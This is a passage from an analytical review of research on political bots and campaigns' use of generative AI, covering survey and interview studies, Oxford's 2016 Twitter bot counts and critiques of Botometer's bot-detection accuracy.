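Olaizola Rosenblat's centre at New York University commissioned a survey to go with the interviews, and in May 2024 the data company Dynata collected answers from 4,586 messaging-app users in nine countries. Sixty-two per cent had received political content on the apps, and 55 per cent of those recipients said at least some of it came from people or accounts they did not know. That share was about two-thirds in Hungary and the United States but 44 per cent in Brazil. The study's conclusion presents the 55 per cent as the share of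 political content that came from unknown senders, which the survey did not measure.

Strangers are also not necessarily propagandists. In a group of several hundred people, most members will be strangers to one another, and some will post about politics because they care about it. The authors add that 52 per cent of those who heard from strangers said the content had influenced their opinions. But the question in their appendix is about political content on messaging apps in general, so it would include messages from friends and family. People's reports about their own opinions are also not evidence about their votes.

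The survey and the new interviews overlap in only five countries: Hungary, India, Mexico, Turkey and the United States. The survey also covered Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa, while the new interviews also covered Bolivia, Nigeria and Tunisia. Even in the five shared countries, the researchers did not trace a particular operator's messages to the people who received them. The survey supports the claim that political messages from strangers are common on these apps, and the interviews explain some of the ways they get there.

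### Consultants and vendors on generative AI

For *Political Machines* (Martin, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), the lab returned to American campaigns, interviewing people between January and April 2024 about generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?* (Hendrix, 2024) lists 21 interviewees: eight Democratic and four Republican consultants, three vendors of political AI tools, a candidate, a digital organiser, and four specialists in law, technology, extremism and platform safety. Few of them were propagandists in the sense of Woolley's earlier work.

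Many also spoke on the record. *Forget Deepfakes* (Jackson and Martin, 2024) gives several informants' full names, including those of the vendor Ilya Mouzykantskii and Shamaine Daniels, a candidate for public office. Readers can therefore check who these people are and what they had to sell, which they could not do for Cassidy or Elmira in 2016. But people speaking on the record are unlikely to confess to deceiving voters. *Self-Regulation Won’t Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI* (Woolley and Trauthig, 2024) reports that none of the interviewees admitted to malicious use, while most worried that their opponents would try it.

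Consultants' most common uses of AI were routine, such as uploading spreadsheets to ChatGPT or similar tools for a first pass at analysing data. Daniels telephoned voters using Ashley, an AI caller supplied by Mouzykantskii's firm. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and disclosed that it was artificial. The campaign could record and transcribe each call, then use AI to condense the transcripts into a short list of points. Daniels said that a two-question poll had cost $15,000 in 2023 and that Ashley cost much less. She and Mouzykantskii both had reasons to praise the system, but she also said that its longest conversation with a voter had lasted only about three minutes.

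People working on federal campaigns told the team they were reluctant to let AI talk to voters. They were watching state and local campaigns, which attract less scrutiny, to see what worked. Most interviewees said they followed unwritten rules against spreading falsehoods or hiding the use of AI, but they disagreed about what the rules covered. Some were excited about avatars that could speak for a candidate, while others thought the avatars were misleading. Woolley and Trauthig concluded that self-regulation would fail because the norms were vague and carried no penalties. The interviews support the point about vagueness well, but the prediction of failure is based more on what consultants suspected of their rivals.

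An informant called Craig made the boldest forecast, saying in 2024 that "the really extremely bad stuff is coming in 2026". Woolley and Trauthig describe him variously as a Democratic consultant and as the co-founder of a political AI company. Someone in that position may know the technology well, but also gains if campaigns believe it is about to become powerful. Attitudes in the trade vary sharply with experience of AI. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025), from the American political consultants' trade body, combined 15 interviews with a survey of 200 members. Among daily users, favourable views of AI's role in 2024 exceeded unfavourable ones by 23 percentage points, while among non-users unfavourable views led by 56. The tone of a sample of 21 could therefore change considerably with its mix of users and non-users.

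For *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 consultants, vendors, technology workers and others between October and December 2024, ten before the election and ten after it, so they could ask about what had happened as well as what people feared. They found that most misuse of AI in 2024 had not come from the campaigns themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the non-profit behind the study, credited AI companies' policies with helping to prevent abuse but warned that those norms were crumbling. This is a more favorable view of company rules than Woolley and Trauthig's, at least for one election.

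Dean Jackson co-wrote both *Political Machines* and *Promise and Peril*, and both studies cover Daniels's AI caller and a chatbot of Francis Suarez, the Miami mayor who ran for president. Both teams also relied largely on consultants and vendors, who are not reliable sources on their own misconduct. The studies' agreement is therefore less persuasive than it would be if two unconnected teams had chosen their own informants.

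Woolley's recent work with Trauthig still focuses on messaging apps. *On WhatsApp I say what I want* (Trauthig and Woolley, 2025) is about diaspora communities in the United States, and their new book covers activists and ordinary users as well as propagandists. Woolley does not appear to have published an interview study of the 2026 midterm elections yet.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that campaigns in 2026 were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. That resembles what Daniels had done by telephone and is very different from what Craig predicted. But the picture is partial, because reporters tend to hear about the uses that campaigns are happy to discuss. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that basic questions about the technology's reliability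 and effectiveness were still open.

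## What interviews show and what counts of accounts show

A bot maker can tell an interviewer what he wanted his accounts to do, but not how many other people were doing the same or how much they all posted. During the 2016 campaign, the Oxford Computational Propaganda Project tried to measure this by counting, and published the results as data memos, which are short reports on the amount of automated or misleading posting around one event. Woolley co-wrote the memo on the election itself, so he has used both methods on the same subject.

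### How a data memo counts automated accounts

*Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) is based on about 19.4 million tweets from 1 to 9 November 2016. The researchers chose 47 hashtags and collected the tweets through Twitter's free data feed, which supplied at most one per cent of all public tweets at any moment. The collection reached that limit on election day.

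The team then sorted 18.9 million tweets by hashtag alone. It counted #MAGA and #CrookedHillary as pro-Trump, #ImWithHer and #NeverTrump as pro-Clinton, and #Election2016 as neutral. Someone who mocked Trump under #Trump therefore added to his total, and a Republican who used #NeverTrump added to Clinton's.

An account counted as highly automated if it posted at least 50 times a day with one of these hashtags, which meant 450 or more tweets over the nine days. Only 4,160 of the 3.7 million accounts did so, but they produced 17.9 per cent of the traffic. They posted 4.9 tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags for each tweet with only pro-Clinton ones.

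Pro-Trump tweets outnumbered pro-Clinton tweets almost three to one in the whole sample, and about 2.6 to one when the highly automated accounts are left out. The ratio of about five to one among the highly automated accounts therefore means that the heaviest posters favoured Trump roughly twice as strongly as everyone else did. That ratio compares tweets, not accounts. In one chapter of his dissertation, Woolley restates it as "over five times as many bots", but a small number of very busy accounts could have produced the same ratio.

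The project had already sampled the three presidential debates, and the memo sets the four events side by side:

| Event | Pro-Trump tweets per pro-Clinton tweet, highly automated accounts | Share of all sampled tweets from those accounts | Hashtags followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First debate | 4.4 | 23.3% | 52 |
| Second debate | 4.2 | 26.1% | 66 |
| Third debate | 6.9 | 27.2% | 72 |
| Election | 4.9 | 17.9% | 47 |

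Kollanyi and colleagues say the gap widened from four to one at the first debate to five to one by election day, but it was widest at the third debate and then narrowed. The hashtags and sample length also changed between events, so small differences between the rows mean little.

The memo acknowledges that very active people might reach the threshold of 50 tweets a day, especially if they mostly retweet, and that some bots lie dormant and fall below it. The threshold could also miss accounts like those that attacked Ted Cruz in April 2016. By Patrick Ruffini's count, 465 accounts sent about 400,000 tweets about Trump in a month, or roughly 29 a day each. Even if all those tweets had carried a hashtag on the Oxford list, the average account would not have counted as highly automated.

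The data don't identify who ran the 4,160 accounts or what they wanted. The memo nevertheless calls the automation "deliberate and strategic" and says that pro-Trump programmers switched it off after the vote. The evidence for this is the timing of the posts, and the sample ended the day after the election. Human users also lose interest in campaign hashtags once a campaign is over, so the timing alone doesn't show that programmers switched anything off.

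The project's later memos covered more than automation. *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election* (2017) examined hashtags about Michigan politics before the same election and measured junk news as well as bot activity. Trump-related hashtags were again more than twice as common as Clinton-related ones. The results gave a fuller picture of what was circulating in Michigan but still did not show who was behind it.

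### When the owner of a flagged account wrote back

The American developer who wrote to Woolley to say he was a person and not a bot provided some information that the counts lacked. His account had produced hundreds of thousands of messages in a fairly short time, most of them for or against one political position. It liked and retweeted other people's posts and also published its own. He explained that he used software to be present online at all hours.

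The Oxford team was right that the account was highly automated. But a posting rate doesn't show whether someone is automating his own opinions or is a contractor running the same software under an invented name. His letter answers that question for only one account, whose owner was annoyed enough to write.

Woolley and Guilbeault tried to combine the two methods on a larger scale in a 2017 paper, which put the campaign fieldwork next to an analysis of about 17 million tweets by 1.8 million users, collected from 1 to 11 November 2016. They identified bots with BotOrNot, a program later renamed Botometer, rather than the 50-a-day rule. The program was trained on examples labelled "bot" and "human", and it scored each account on more than 1,000 features, such as timing, wording and contacts. Any account that scored above 0.5 counted as a bot.

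They could score only 157,504 users, fewer than one in ten. The other accounts, they said, were closed to the program or no longer existed. It classified 15,805 of the scored users, or 10 per cent, as bots. The missing accounts could mean the true share was higher, since platforms and owners often delete bots.

Woolley and Guilbeault next mapped who retweeted whom. In the largest connected group of users who had retweeted each other, 3,517 of 38,306 accounts were probable bots. To see which accounts remained in the dense centre, they removed the least connected ones layer by layer (k-core decomposition). Nearly a third of the bots were in layers where every account had at least ten connections. They also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others, and 204 bots scored above the average for all users. They concluded that bots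 had reached positions of "measurable influence".

They also compared the largest group of bots that retweeted one another under each candidate's hashtags, which had 944 accounts for Trump and 264 for Clinton. The Trump accounts were more tightly linked than chance would predict, while the Clinton accounts were not, and the authors took this as a sign of coordination. They called both groups botnets, although they did not know whether one person or organisation ran either. Enthusiastic supporters who retweet their friends also form tight clusters, so a comparison with randomly generated networks is a weak test of coordination.

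Some of the paper's other figures are hard to accept. It describes a network of 15,904 people who had retweeted at least one of 695 bots, and says that about two people on average had retweeted each bot, but those totals imply an average of at least about 23. Among the five most retweeted "bots" was @TeamTrump, the Trump campaign's official account. The authors warned that BotOrNot often mistook organisations' accounts, such as @BarackObama, for bots. A campaign account that thousands of supporters retweet is influential, but those retweets are not evidence of hidden automation.

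Even after combining the two methods, the authors wrote that nobody knew exactly who was responsible, and listed Russian hackers, rogue campaigners and ordinary citizens as possibilities. The informants had not led them to the owners of the accounts in the network, and the authors could not tell from the network which accounts belonged to people like their informants. The two halves of the paper cover the same election but mostly describe different bots.

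### People labelled as bots

The most severe criticism of this kind of counting comes from Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*. They argue that such studies are circular. A program that sorts accounts with as few errors as possible should call an account a bot only when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human)

Here x stands for the account's features, and p(Bot) is the share of bots among all the accounts. The program needs an estimate of p(Bot) to apply the rule, but p(Bot) is what the researcher set out to measure. Moving the cut-off score has the same effect as changing the estimate. This matters because the scores of bots and people overlap in practice, so a researcher who expects many bots can choose a low cut-off and get a high count.

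Gallwitz and Kreil also tested Botometer on accounts known to belong to people. In April 2018 it classed 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure for Congress was 0.4 per cent, possibly because the tool's makers had added those accounts to its training examples. But it still labelled 12 per cent of Nobel laureates and 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists as bots. It also misclassified 60.7 per cent of the real bots in one public collection as human.

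Gallwitz and Kreil then inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged in ordinary use. One earlier study had estimated that 9.9 per cent of the followers of German political parties were bots. When they repeated the procedure in 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8 per cent. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once. For a study of tweets about vaccines, they checked 121 flagged accounts and judged that people ran 116 of them without automation, including a paediatrician in California and a medical student in Rwanda. The other five used some automation, but none was spreading propaganda against vaccines.

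These results seriously weaken the network analysis of 2016. Woolley and Guilbeault labelled 10 per cent of their accounts as bots, using an earlier version of the same tool and the most common cut-off. If the tool mislabelled people in the 2016 sample as often as it mislabelled Nobel laureates, it could have produced that figure from a sample with no bots. The comparison is not exact. The version was different, and everyone in the 2016 sample had recently tweeted about the election, so the sample excluded the dormant accounts that Botometer often mislabels. But Woolley and Guilbeault do not report checking a sample by hand, so readers cannot tell how many of the 15,805 were people.

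This criticism applies less to the Oxford memos because they did not rely on Botometer. Gallwitz and Kreil dismiss simple rules for spotting bots as crude, but they did not inspect any of the 4,160 accounts. Some of those accounts are hard to explain without software, since the busiest 20 averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, or almost one a minute around the clock.

Other researchers had reached a similar but milder conclusion. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) at Harvard summarised a test by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who followed the Botometer scores of 4,134 known bots and humans for three months. The scores were imprecise, especially for non-English accounts, and varied over time, so even a strict cut-off misclassified some humans as bots and some bots as humans.

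Defenders of bot research start from a different premise. In *Botometer 101*, a guide to the tool, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) describe social bots as ubiquitous and say that anyone who studies social media data has to deal with them properly. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) warns against generalising too far from results and separates bots from social bots and malicious social bots. Part of the dispute is about definitions. The developer who wrote to Woolley was running a bot if the word covers any automated account, but not if it requires deception. But the 116 people in the vaccine sample are not bots under any of these definitions.

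Gallwitz and Kreil also claim more than their evidence supports. They write that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero, and that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. But finding no malicious bots in a sample of 121 accounts is still compatible with a rate of up to about 2.5 per cent, or nearly 5,000 of the 198,000 accounts that the vaccine study had flagged. They also did not examine accounts that Botometer had classified as human, which is where a well-made bot would be.

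Several of Woolley's informants told him that they ran automated accounts for political ends, and Olaf showed him some. This is good evidence that such people existed, whatever their number, and counting accounts cannot provide it. Gallwitz and Kreil ask researchers to publish account names so that others can check them, but Woolley's promise of anonymity usually prevents this.

### How far the testimony can be trusted

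Researchers can test a detection program on accounts whose owners they know, but they have no comparable test for what informants tell them. Olaf's figure of several thousand accounts, for example, rests only on his word, and he may have had reason to exaggerate. Campaign consultants had more reason to play down what they did. Woolley found some of them "cagey and defensive" about whether it was legitimate to sway voters with fake profiles.

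Builders can also be honest but mistaken about their reach. One informant had tracked a smear campaign in which hundreds of bots tweeted rumours about a single person. The campaign distressed the target, but the accounts were new and had no followers, so almost nobody else would have seen the tweets unless they looked up the target's profile. The sender could have truthfully reported a very large number of tweets. Walter, an amateur builder whose bots argued with his opponents, told Woolley that bots work only if you can verify that your message is reaching people. Few builders in the study seem to have had a way to check this.

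Pseudonyms stop outsiders from checking any of this, and snowball recruitment favours people who know one another and are willing to talk. If three of them agree, they may just be repeating a story shared within the trade. Still, one truthful builder is enough to show that a private citizen could run a large group of accounts, and a detailed description of a method can be useful even if the speaker exaggerates how well it worked. But more interviews of the same kind would not show how common the practice was.

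Woolley accepts most of these limits. He writes in his dissertation that the study is neither reproducible nor generalisable and makes no causal inferences, and he credits computational studies with providing the general picture. But in other chapters he makes two claims that need the kind of evidence he says he lacks.

The dissertation claims that citizens' bots spread the most propaganda. The same sentence in the 2017 paper included the word "probably", which the dissertation drops without offering a new measurement. To support the claim, Woolley would need to know how much each kind of operator posted. He could not learn this from interviews with builders who were willing to talk, or from counts of accounts, because the counts do not identify owners.

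The other claim is that bots helped Trump win. Woolley writes that unofficial bots and the marketing services of the social media companies "came together to aid in the campaign communication efforts that won him the election". Testing this would require estimating how people would have voted without the bots. His informants could not provide that estimate, and several thought bots were a waste of money. The large number of pro-Trump bots does not show that they won him votes, because a candidate who is already attracting enthusiastic supporters will probably also attract more people who automate their accounts.

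Park makes a related criticism of Woolley's 2023 book. Because Woolley declines to concentrate on numbers, Park writes, readers sometimes find it hard to judge how large these campaigns were compared with genuine political movements. Woolley argues in the book that how people make propaganda matters as much as the quantity they produce. This is a fair defence of studying makers, but it does not answer Park, since a reader can understand how a phone farm works without knowing how many there are. Park suggests checking the anecdotes against bot-detection data. Woolley and Guilbeault had already tried that in 2017, and Botometer's errors show that this could produce a precise but wrong number.

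### Changing votes and changing the discussion

Neither interviews nor counts of accounts were designed to measure how propaganda affects voters. In the best-known attempt to measure this for the 2016 US election, Gregory Eady and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2023) studied exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter. They surveyed American users more than once during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts that could have appeared in their feeds. One per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and those who saw the most were largely strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

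That is evidence against a large direct effect, at least from this campaign on this platform. It does not cover domestic bots or Facebook, and Twitter has changed a lot since. The concentration of exposure is also a reason for caution about the memos' totals, because a vast number of tweets can reach mainly people who already agree with them.

Woolley and Guilbeault asked instead whether bots could influence the flow of political information. They called it a "straw-man argument" to dismiss bots because nobody can trace votes directly to social media activity. A bot might change which subjects trend, which stories reporters notice, or whether a harassed journalist keeps writing, without changing anyone's vote. A survey that compares individual users by what they saw in their feeds would miss much of this, because a story that moves from Twitter to television reaches people who saw none of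 the original posts.

The evidence for this effect is more promising but still incomplete. If 4,160 accounts produced nearly 18 per cent of the tweets in the Oxford sample, they could plausibly have pushed subjects up the trending lists. But the team did not examine the lists or compare them with what they would have shown without those accounts. The network analysis is also incomplete, because an account can be central to a discussion while only repeating what everyone else is already saying. To show that bots changed the discussion, a researcher would need to trace a particular message from automated accounts to people or news outlets that would not otherwise have picked it up. The false accusation against Martha Coakley in 2010 is closer to such evidence than anything in the 2016 counts, because news organisations repeated it after bots had spread it.
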